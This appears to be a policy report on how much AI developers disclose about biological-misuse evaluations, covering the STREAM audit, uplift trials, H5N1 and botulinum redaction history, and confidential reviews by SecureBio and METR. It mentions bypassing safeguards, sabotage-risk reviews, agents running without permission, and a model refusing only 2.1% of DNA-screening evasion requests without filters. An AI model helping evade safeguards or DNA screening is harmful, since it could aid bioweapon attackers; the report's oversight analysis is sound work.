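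Accreditation by an independent body would take some of this choice away from developers. Government scientists could also bring knowledge that developers and private evaluators lack. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment may be particularly useful in classified areas. The group with access would still be small, but its members would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

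### The public still has to trust someone

Under confidential access, the public has to trust a reviewer's account of evidence it cannot see. This is an improvement only if the reviewer is more independent than the company, which outsiders may find hard to judge. For example, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to help assess evaluation projects, but the contracts were secret, so the researchers had to judge access and independence from what they could observe.

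An evaluator can also depend on a developer without taking its money. If SecureBio or METR published a harsh report, the developer could give that evaluator less time with the next model or choose another one. A legal right of access would largely remove this threat for a government body, and a long-term agreement would reduce it for a private one.

A weak review could do more harm than no review. A statement that experts have examined a model sounds reassuring even if they had two days and saw only what the company selected. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that merely announcing a review could create a false sense of security. A review's conclusions can also go out of date when the company changes the model or its safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

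The public can check some of a reviewer's work if the developer publishes everything that is safe to publish. If a reviewer approves a biological test and outside scientists then find an obvious error in its published scoring method, they would have good reason to doubt the reviewer's judgement of the hidden questions too. Reviewers can also publish their contract terms, how long they had for the review and what the company refused to show them, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

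## How much of the missing detail would be dangerous to publish

All sides accept that some details of a biological test are dangerous to publish and others are harmless, but they disagree about how much of the missing material is dangerous. If most of it is, readers have to accept large gaps and rely on confidential reviewers. If most of it is harmless, developers could close many of the gaps without helping an attacker.

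### An audit of three model reports

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues checked three model reports against STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025 and were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to compare.

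For most tests, two auditors did the initial scoring separately, but only one did it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each criterion, they noted the relevant evidence in the model report and decided whether the developer had met the criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three auditors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment. A developer that withheld sensitive details could still get credit if a third party attested to them.

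STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated graders. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, and for eight of those 16, at least one report met it in full. No report met any of the other seven, even in part. So for most criteria, at least one company had been willing to publish something.

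Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but they also left out different details about it. Google gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Because its two rivals had already published expert scores, Google would have a weak case for calling them dangerous.

The audit has limits. The companies could not have followed STREAM, because it did not exist when they wrote their reports. All three auditors helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people might score some items differently. The audit also covered only benchmarks, while red-teaming and uplift trials may produce more dangerous material.

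### Which omissions could be hazardous

Neither STREAM nor the audit sorts the criteria by hazard. The table below sorts them by whether meeting a criterion in full might require a developer to publish technical details useful to an attacker. This sorting is a judgement, and a biosecurity expert might classify some of them differently.

| Part of STREAM | Could help an attacker | Would hardly help an attacker |
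|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Threat model; sample question and answer | Scores that would show or rule out a capability |
| Test design and grading | Grading instructions | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; how the answer key was made; who or what graded; agreement between graders |
| Elicitation | Safeguards and attempts to get past them; elicitation methods | Model version |
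| Model's results | Results under other test conditions | Summary scores; error margins and number of runs |
| Comparison with people | None | Who took the test; their scores; their working conditions |
| Interpretation | None | Overall conclusion; evidence that would change it; forecast for future models; time staff had to consider the results; disagreements |

For some of the missing details, it was hard to judge whether publishing them would be dangerous. STREAM asks only for an outline of the threat model, but a fuller version could reveal a route to a weapon. Grading instructions may contain the correct answers. Results under other conditions could show which tools make a model most useful to an attacker. A high score might attract attention, but the industry's own guidance recommends publishing benchmark scores.

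On this sorting, six of the 23 criteria cover details that could be hazardous to publish, so information hazards can explain at most six omissions in any one test. The first three columns of numbers below are taken from the audit or calculated from its figures by subtraction.

| Test | Criteria that applied | Met at least partly | Missed | Most that hazard could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA | 20 | 11 | 9 | 6 (67%) |
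| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 22 | 8 | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 23 | 11 | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 19 | 5 | 14 | 6 (43%) |

The last column assumes that the developer missed all six hazardous criteria and had a good safety reason every time. Even then, safety would explain at most two-thirds of the omissions for ProtocolQA and at most half for each of the other tests. If one more criterion counted as hazardous, these limits would rise to 78% for ProtocolQA and to between 50% and 58% for the others.

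The true share is probably lower, because a developer can partly meet most of the six criteria safely. A redacted question with a redacted answer earns half a point, and so does a basic list of elicitation methods. The table counts a criterion as missed only if the developer published too little for partial credit.

Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no report met: a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Publishing the first two could be hazardous, but for a sample question, the hazard is a reason to redact part of it rather than omit it.

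Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, or whether a brief summary was enough for a correct answer. They could have learned this from one redacted question, and publishing it probably would not have spoiled the test for later models, since the other 32 would still have been secret.

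A developer can say what evidence would change its conclusion without revealing any biological details. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer raises its risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that novices' success rises by at least 30 percentage points. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole. That is a reasonable explanation for not publishing a rule, but it is unrelated to the risk of helping attackers.

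Haste may explain many of the harmless gaps. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write model reports to tight commercial deadlines, often with contributions from several teams and outside evaluators. They also found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of the criteria. Companies could therefore probably have published more with little effort, but the omissions are only weak evidence that they were hiding something.

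A search found no published scoring of 2026 model reports against STREAM. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and parts of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 report fit this. In the passages that Turner reproduces, OpenAI describes EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can invent new methods for making predictions in biology. OpenAI explains that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate, lists the five areas the tasks cover, and says that it grades novelty separately from accuracy. Readers learn why the test matters for safety without learning a route to a weapon. But these few passages don't show how the whole report would score.

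### Where STREAM and the industry's guidance conflict

In its reporting tiers, the Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing much the same things as STREAM does, so citing the tiers would not help a developer defend most of its omissions.

| What STREAM asks for | Where the Forum puts it | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the threat model | Research question and field public; full threat model for trusted networks | Little |
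| One sample question, redacted if necessary | Public | None |
| Test design and scoring | Public for public benchmarks; in outline for private ones | Some, for private tests |
| Model version | Public, unless this would advertise a vulnerable model | Little |
| Safeguards and attempts to get past them | Risk levels with and without safeguards public; specific weaknesses private | Little, since developers may omit working methods |
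| Scores and statistical uncertainty | Benchmark accuracy and limits on statistical power public | None |
| Human comparison scores | Public | None |
| Elicitation methods | Trusted networks; hours spent or general principles may be public | Yes |
| How the results led to the risk rating | Rating public; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Yes |
| Design of uplift trials (advice only, not scored) | Trusted networks or private | Yes |

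For full marks on elicitation, a developer must describe any data it used for extra training, the limits on the model's computing time and, if possible, some of the prompts. McCaslin and colleagues describe an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions but reaches 63.7% when testers give it extra software, raise its resource limits and keep the best of five answers.

An attacker would gain little from learning that testers kept the best of five answers, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same question five times. Training data that improves a model's virology skills is far more sensitive, because an attacker could use it to retrain an open model. Developers could avoid much of the conflict between transparency and security by publishing the ordinary settings and sharing the specialised prompts and data in confidence, but the specialised methods may also be trade secrets.

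The conflict over interpretation also depends on the level of detail. The sample text in STREAM ranks an imaginary developer's evidence, placing a novice trial first and a multiple-choice benchmark well below it. The developer mentions 12 threat scenarios that it can't describe because of information hazards, but still reports its conclusions from them. An attacker would learn little from this. An account of which steps of an attack the model performed well on would be much more useful to an attacker, and the Frontier Model Forum has good reason to keep that within trusted networks.

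The two disagree most about uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues advise evaluators to disclose as much about the task as is feasible and safe, and to report how they recruited participants, which models the participants used and how they prevented cheating. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the detailed methods private or share them only within trusted networks.

### What one uplift trial published

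The Forum has since helped fund a trial whose methods were published in detail. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

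The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. To keep the trial safe, the researchers used harmless substitutes and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

The main result was the share of people who completed the three core tasks:

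- with AI models: 4 of 77, or 5.2%
- with the internet only: 5 of 76, or 6.6%
- ratio: 5.2 ÷ 6.6 = 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62

The difference was not statistically significant, but if the researchers had published only that, many readers would have concluded that the models did not help. The interval ranged from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

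Hong and colleagues also disclosed that they had planned the trial assuming 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 36% figure is of no use to an attacker, but readers need it to judge how reassuring the result is.

Some of the other findings were more sensitive. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers. An attacker could learn from these results which tasks to trust a chatbot with and which need other help. The second finding may soon be outdated, because newer tools designed for biology make fewer such errors.

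An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and approved publication. The board included a representative of the Frontier Model Forum. The board's approval suggests that the general advice to keep the methods of uplift trials private is too broad, at least for trials that use harmless substitutes.

The researchers published their pre-registration, analysis plan, code and the standard for success on each task. Their data availability statement lists no chat transcripts or individual participants' data, and it gives no reason for leaving them out. The conversations may have been kept secret because answers from models without safety classifiers could be hazardous, but privacy could also be a reason.

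A developer might find it harder to be this open than Hong and colleagues, who had a fairly reassuring result and were not testing their own unreleased product. If a trial found that a new model tripled novices' success, publishing that result could attract attackers. The developer could still publish the number of participants and how they were recruited, because those details would still be harmless. Describing the task might be a problem in a trial like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, in which people worked on plans for acquiring biological weapons.

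### Chatbot transcripts and public information

Developers sometimes defend their models by arguing that the answers contain nothing new. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from April, describes more than a dozen conversations that scientists shared with the Times. In them, chatbots explained how to buy genetic material, turn it into weapons and release them in public places. One scientist asked a Google tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic and received an 8,000-word answer. He said the answer contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

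Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to enable harm. Google added that its biologists had reviewed conversations with an earlier Gemini model and found the information public and harmless. In a short summary of the article, SFist attributed the reply that the information was public to all three companies, but in the full text only Google says this about the transcripts. OpenAI made a similar point about a doctor in India who had consulted ChatGPT and whom police accused of trying to make a toxin.

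A developer can't easily claim both that its chatbot's answers are harmless because the facts in them are public and that similar answers from a test are too hazardous to publish. If public facts make an answer harmless, the developer could print it as an example in its model report. The developer might reply that selecting and organising public facts can make them dangerous, but that would also apply to its chatbot's answers.

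A chatbot can also give people ideas. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a model before release. He told the newspaper that the model answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". This weakens the argument that a chatbot only repeats what a determined person could look up, because that person would first have to know what to look for.

Still, a company can hold both positions without contradicting itself. Many of the transcripts came from public models with their usual safeguards, while developers often test versions without those safeguards. OpenAI could say that its two pandemic experts, who were looking for non-public information, found something hazardous and that the Indian doctor's searches were harmless.

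Google's reply is a little harder to interpret because the company also said that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including the one for the virus instructions. Google may be blocking some harmless answers as a precaution, as Anthropic says it does. A developer could withhold harmless test answers for the same reason, but it should then call this caution rather than claim that publishing them would help an attacker.

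A consistent developer would apply the same standard to its chatbot's answers and its test results, such as how much the information adds to what an attacker can easily find. If a chatbot's answer about threats to livestock meets that standard, a similar question and answer from a benchmark should also be safe enough to publish.

People can apply this standard to the same text and disagree. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. The public cannot settle the dispute between such experts and the companies without reading the full transcripts, which could be dangerous to release.

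The scientists worried that news coverage could guide attackers, but they hoped that public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer. They held back the most dangerous parts, and Esvelt, who supplied many of the conversations, considered some too dangerous to share. Still, the article told readers roughly what the chatbots had been asked, how long one answer was and what outside experts thought of the answers. OpenAI told readers less about its exercise with the two pandemic experts.

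Relman asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen in his conversation because he feared inspiring an attack. He did not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. The company added some safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient. Naming the company might have shown attackers which chatbot to try, but it would also have let the public know whose safeguards he was criticising.

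## What happened when biologists withheld findings

Withholding a dangerous detail makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes. AI developers have not tested for biological misuse long enough for anyone to measure the harm prevented or the harm caused. Biologists faced the same choice earlier, and some of the harm from their decisions is now known.

Biologists have a short record of withholding findings. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no life-science journal that had redacted a paper for security reasons before autumn 2013. Two years earlier, the US government had tried and failed to arrange the redaction of two papers on bird flu.

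### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but is often fatal when it does. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths. Nearly all known patients had caught the virus from poultry, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily between mammals.

In 2011 two research groups each produced a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects but did not realise that the results could be misused until the groups submitted their papers, according to Gottron and Shea's *Publishing Scientific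 Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2012), a report for the US Congress.

The government asked its expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review the papers. The board decided that full publication would do more harm than good. It wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that someone would need to repeat the experiments. The government passed this request on to the journals and said it was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need for the details (NIH, *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011).

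The Frontier Model Forum now proposes a similar approach for AI tests, sharing conclusions with everyone and methods only with a trusted group. The board had never recommended a redaction before. In 2005 it had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

The government could not order the journals to comply. The editors agreed to consider cuts, but only if flu researchers and health officials could get the full details some other way. John Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a system for this. He was frustrated that it still had none, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

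### Why nobody built the access system

Someone would have had to store the withheld details, decide which scientists could see them and judge new applicants for years to come. Gottron and Shea also asked what penalty would deter readers from sharing the information or publishing later work that revealed it. Scientists often discuss early results at conferences, so a restriction imposed when a paper is finished may come too late.

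American export controls cover information as well as equipment, but they exempt basic research if scientists share it freely. The two groups lost this exemption when they reluctantly agreed to limit access. Dutch controls also applied to Fouchier's work. According to GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), the government needed special export licences to let foreign experts read the revised papers at a meeting of the board. The experts read paper copies and had to hand them back.

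Another objection was diplomatic. Under an international agreement, countries supply samples of flu viruses and share in the benefits of research on them. If the United States kept the results from some of those countries, they might stop sending samples.

In February 2012 the WHO brought together 22 experts to discuss the two papers. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that they agreed redaction was "not viable", partly because nobody could set up and regulate an access system quickly enough. They favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The group included Kawaoka, Fouchier and representatives of the institute that had funded them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), so it was not neutral.

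Accounts differ on what the government told the advisory board when it met again in March. Michael Imperiale, a member, told GBH that officials had said a system for sharing the findings with only some people "wouldn't be possible". NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the official account, says the government had not yet found a way to do this but was still looking. Either way, the board had to choose between full publication and none, and Imperiale's account suggests that this was a big reason it changed its mind.

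An AI developer has an easier task because it could show a withheld test result to a handful of evaluators under contract, whereas the flu system had to serve researchers and health officials around the world. The developer also controls the results from the start, before anyone has presented them at a conference. Export controls could still cause trouble if some evaluators are foreign. A developer could also repeat the government's mistake if it waits for an alarming result before looking for a reviewer.

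### The board reverses its decision

Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers by the March meeting. Their results also looked somewhat less alarming than before, because one of them had clarified that his altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The board heard new evidence about the spread of H5N1 and received a classified security briefing. It then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some corrections.

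NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides of the divided vote:

| Issue | The 12 who favoured publication | The 6 who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misuse in the near term | Low, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | High, because the viruses appeared to be both |
| Value to health officials | The details could improve monitoring and help officials prepare | Monitoring was too slow to catch such a virus in time, and a focus on these mutations could distract from others |
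| International cooperation | Redaction could damage it | It was essential, but the benefits were unlikely to arrive soon |

All 18 voting members had read the same full text but still disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Reviewers given confidential access to a biological test could also disagree, so their public statement should include any dissent. If the board had published only its majority view, readers would not have known that a third of its members thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the virus.

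One of the dissenters, the flu expert Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting was "one-sided". According to CTV News, he objected that the board heard how the papers could help scientists monitor the virus, but not how well existing monitoring worked. NIH replied to his criticisms in writing. Even when reviewers see the complete document, then, the people who brief them can affect their verdict by choosing what else to show them, and an AI developer that briefs its own evaluators can do the same.

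*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Dutch export controls delayed Fouchier's paper further, and *Science* published it in June, about eight months after the board's first review. In the meantime, the missing details were available to the board, the WHO's experts and the independent assessors *Nature* had asked to weigh the risks.

Nobody can know whether the delay prevented any harm. Later events won't show whether publishing the papers was right, either. Even if nobody ever misuses them, the six dissenters could still have been right that the risk was too high, because a catastrophe that has only a small chance of happening usually doesn't happen.

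The drawbacks are a little easier to identify. Scientists who monitor flu had to wait for details that might have helped them, which was the concern Lewis and colleagues raised about these papers. But leading flu researchers had also paused their own experiments of this kind during the dispute, so the redaction request was not the only thing slowing the work. A more lasting drawback was that *Nature*'s editors announced they would not consider redacting key details or restricting access to a paper again. *Science*'s editors still supported an international access system.

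### A test for when to restrict a finding

After the dispute, the advisory board listed four features that could justify restricting research on H5N1:

- it creates a virus that could do substantial harm
- the harm could happen soon
- vaccines, drugs or other defences are missing or inadequate
- someone could misuse the findings with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to get

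A finding need not have all four, and one can be serious enough to decide the matter. The board admitted that the decision depends on "informed but subjective judgments".

The last feature helps distinguish between AI test results. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards might have it, but a score comparing the model with experts would not. A detailed answer key on a dangerous virus would fall in between, depending on how much laboratory skill an attacker needed to use it.

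The board thought that only a very small part of biological research would need restrictions. An NIH count from the same year supports this view. Under a new government policy, the agency checked 785 projects that used certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and classed 10 as research of concern. Seven of the 10 involved flu. The share would probably be higher among AI developers' biological tests, because developers design many of them around weapons.

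### The botulinum toxin that seemed to have no antidote

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and the US government keeps a stockpile of antitoxin in case of an attack. In October 2013, scientists at a California Department of Public Health laboratory reported a new type of the toxin, the first in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby, and they reported that none of the available antitoxins worked against it.

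GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that Stephen Arnon, who led the research on a new botulinum toxin, asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence in case someone used it to make a weapon. The journal normally required authors to put such sequences in a public database, but made an exception. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the aim was to keep anyone from making the toxin before an antitoxin existed.

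The journal planned to publish the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin. Its deputy editor, David Hooper, told the health reporter Helen Branswell that the finding was too important to keep from other scientists until then. Fouchier, who had just been through his own dispute, asked why the authors could not have waited to publish.

The journal planned to release the sequence once there was an antitoxin, but researchers needed the sequence, or at least the bacterium, to develop one, and the California laboratory shared neither.

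A commentary in the journal stated that a committee from several parts of the US government had reviewed and approved the papers. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied this on behalf of the US health department. Officials had talked to Arnon about his work, but they had not seen the manuscripts or recommended withholding the sequence. A company that writes in a model report that it "consulted" a government institute could also give readers the false impression that the government had checked its decision to withhold results, unless it states what the institute read.

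### What other laboratories found

Some scientists doubted the claim from the beginning. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) pointed out that the bacterium made two toxins at once, so it was hard to tell which had killed the laboratory mice. He also thought it was unclear whether the California team had checked that its antitoxins worked. In the team's experiments, a combination of existing antitoxins had protected the mice, which suggested to him that the toxin was mainly a hybrid of two known types.

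Johnson had studied the bacterium for 30 years and could see the problem from the published half of the evidence, but he could not prove his point without the bacterium itself. In much the same way, Luca Righetti saw a problem with OpenAI's tests of o1-preview from what had been published.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, waited two years for a sample. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that, once the sample arrived, tests on mice and nerve cells showed that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked. The toxin was a natural hybrid, as Johnson had suspected.

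Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the genetic sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the first papers. They knew about the CDC's early results and no longer considered the sequence so risky. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published their full study in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which might have been weaker than the newer one, but she called this "just my guess".

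The reason for withholding the toxin's sequence, that no available antitoxin worked, turned out to be wrong, but the toxin still deserved attention. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins work much less efficiently against it than against the standard types. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2016), which Arnon co-wrote, still argued for stronger and safer antitoxins.

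### The cost of an alarming claim that nobody can check

The California team withheld the data because the toxin seemed untreatable, but without the data, other scientists could not find out that it was treatable. A false claim of danger can go uncorrected for as long as the people who make it also control the evidence.

In this case, withholding the findings mostly endangered the public's defences. For about two years, the CDC could not test whether its stockpiled antitoxin would protect people from the new toxin. The antitoxin turned out to work, but if it had failed, researchers would have lost that time to develop a better one.

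No one knows whether the secrecy also stopped an attack. The missing sequence would have been an obstacle to anyone trying to make the toxin, but there is no way to count the people who might have tried. The toxin could still harm people even though doctors could treat the poisoning, so the secrecy may have had some value.

According to CIDRAP's summary, Paul Keim, a former chair of the advisory board, praised the California team for recognising the danger and thought the journal had been right to publish the warning without the recipe. He also approved of how qualified laboratories eventually received the bacterium under the government's rules for dangerous organisms, but he thought they should have had it sooner, perhaps even before the first papers came out.

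Keim also thought the team should have shared the sequence in confidence. Other researchers had to work it out again, which he considered a waste. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that the owner could agree in advance to release it by a certain date. Either arrangement would keep scientists from using security as an excuse to hold back their rivals. The California department replied that it had little experience with such findings and had chosen to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat.

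Keim's two suggestions resemble the proposals for confidential review of AI tests and the Frontier Model Forum's deadline for sharing weaknesses. If a developer announced that its model could help with a new kind of weapon but withheld the evidence, an evaluator could repeat the test before officials spent money on the wrong defence.

### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

In October 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft study of AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders, which is meant to stop suppliers from sending customers the genetic material for something dangerous. The researchers told the people who could fix the problem before they told the public. When the paper came out, the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, a third party of the kind Keim had wanted, held the study's data under tiered access.

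The order of events was the opposite of that in the botulinum case, where the public heard the warning while the people responsible for the defences were still waiting for the evidence. This case also avoided the flu board's difficulty, because a custodian for the data was already in place when the paper appeared. When an outside organisation holds the data, access does not have to depend on the goodwill of the company that did the research.

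The benefit of withholding is also easier to test when the finding is a weakness in screening than when it is a virus. Once suppliers have changed their software, someone with the data can run the same designs through it and count how many it catches. This would show whether the delay gave defenders time to fix the weakness, but not whether any attacker would have found it in the meantime.

The same check would work for a jailbreak. After fixing its filters, a developer could let a reviewer retry the jailbreak before publishing anything about it.

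### Where the comparison with AI tests fails

A virus or toxin is as dangerous ten years after its discovery as on the first day, unless someone develops a defence. AI models can be replaced within months. Anthropic followed Mythos 5 with two newer versions within five months. If outsiders had to wait 14 months for the evidence on Mythos 5, as scientists did for the botulinum sequence, they would be checking a model the company had long since replaced.

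Delay therefore does more harm in AI, but publishing later can also be safer once new models have arrived. A list of tasks on which an old model beat experts is of limited use to an attacker once the company has withdrawn that model, although newer models can probably do the same tasks.

AI companies also have different incentives from the flu researchers. Kawaoka and Fouchier wanted to publish, and they reluctantly agreed to the redactions after a government panel asked for them. Because secrecy was a sacrifice for them, their consent was some evidence that they took the danger seriously. An AI company decides for itself what to withhold, and it sells the product that the results describe. It may lose nothing by withholding a result and may gain a good deal, so its decision is weaker evidence that the result is dangerous.

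A company could also benefit from exaggerating a danger, since customers may be more willing to pay for a model said to be too powerful to describe. The botulinum case shows that honest scientists can overstate a threat without such a motive, and that correcting the error can take more than a year.

Anyone with an account can run harmless versions of a test on a public AI model, whereas Johnson could not examine the toxin until the California laboratory released the bacterium. Such checks will catch some exaggerated claims. They help less with the most serious ones, which usually concern a model without its safeguards, because only the developer can provide such a model.

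## Whether outside reviewers can check what the public cannot see

AI companies have shared enough private evidence with outside reviewers that people can judge how confidential review works in practice. Reviewers have found mistakes that the public could not have found, but the companies have often controlled what the reviewers could publish.

Only one of the main examples, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), concerns biology. It describes 18 days of pre-release tests on OpenAI's model.

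The other reviews cover different dangers, so they are useful here only for the terms the companies agreed to. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's argument that the same model could not automate scientific research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and considers whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission. In the summer of 2026, METR and the safety non-profit Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI for a pilot review, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

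| Review | What the reviewers could use | Time | The company's power over the public text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (biology) | Versions of the model with and without safeguards | 18 days | Could ask for the removal of confidential business information | OpenAI supplied a version that refused more dangerous requests |
| Anthropic's sabotage report | The full text, and answers to more than two dozen questions | 3 weeks | Could redact the review or block it | Anthropic revised its report |
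| Anthropic's section on automated research | A private supplement and correspondence with staff | 7 weeks | Could redact the review or block it | METR expected Anthropic to correct a survey result |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, their raw reasoning and private company information | 1 month | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report | METR made minor edits to its own text |
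| Pilot inside OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 3 weeks | Could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose the redactions | OpenAI reported repairs that the reviewers had not verified |

### A biological weakness that customers could not have seen

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. A released model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters block dangerous conversations. SecureBio tested a version with the biological filters switched off, a version without either protection, and versions with the full protection customers would get.

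One test measured whether an AI agent could get around the screening of DNA orders. The fully protected versions refused every request, so a customer would not have noticed a problem. With the filters off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests, though earlier pre-release models had refused all of them without the filters.

SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then provided an updated version, which refused 100% of the requests with the filters off. The model's own refusals matter even if the filters work well, because attackers sometimes get past filters and companies sometimes switch them off for trusted customers.

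Public testing of the finished product would not have revealed this weakness directly, and OpenAI could not safely have given everyone a version without filters. In this case, confidential access revealed the weakness, which publishing more test results could not have done.

SecureBio also reported early enough for its finding to be useful. OpenAI had 18 days to respond between the preliminary findings and the model's release on 17 November. SecureBio's final report came on 13 November, only four days before the release. If OpenAI had first heard of the problem then, it might have had to choose between delaying the model and releasing it with a known weakness.

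The length of access also mattered. In April, SecureBio had only a week with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Another week-long window would have ended before OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, so SecureBio could not have tested the repair.

There are two reasons for caution. OpenAI might have found the problem without SecureBio, since it also tests its own models. And SecureBio measured the fix with the same test that had exposed the weakness, so OpenAI could have trained the model to pass that test without fixing the wider problem. Requests that OpenAI had never seen would be a better check.

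SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, 15 days after the release. It reported the refusal rates and the scores of unprotected models on the same test (69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra). SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, therefore considered summary scores safe to publish even for a task this sensitive, at least after OpenAI had dealt with the refusals. A developer that withholds a similar score would need to explain why its case is different.

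Some of the findings supported OpenAI. SecureBio concluded that the new model's biological abilities had changed in mixed ways, with no clear leap. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, but scored lower than Astra on two other tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio decided how to run the tests, so readers have more reason to believe this reassuring result than if OpenAI had reported it alone.

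### A mistake in a public summary

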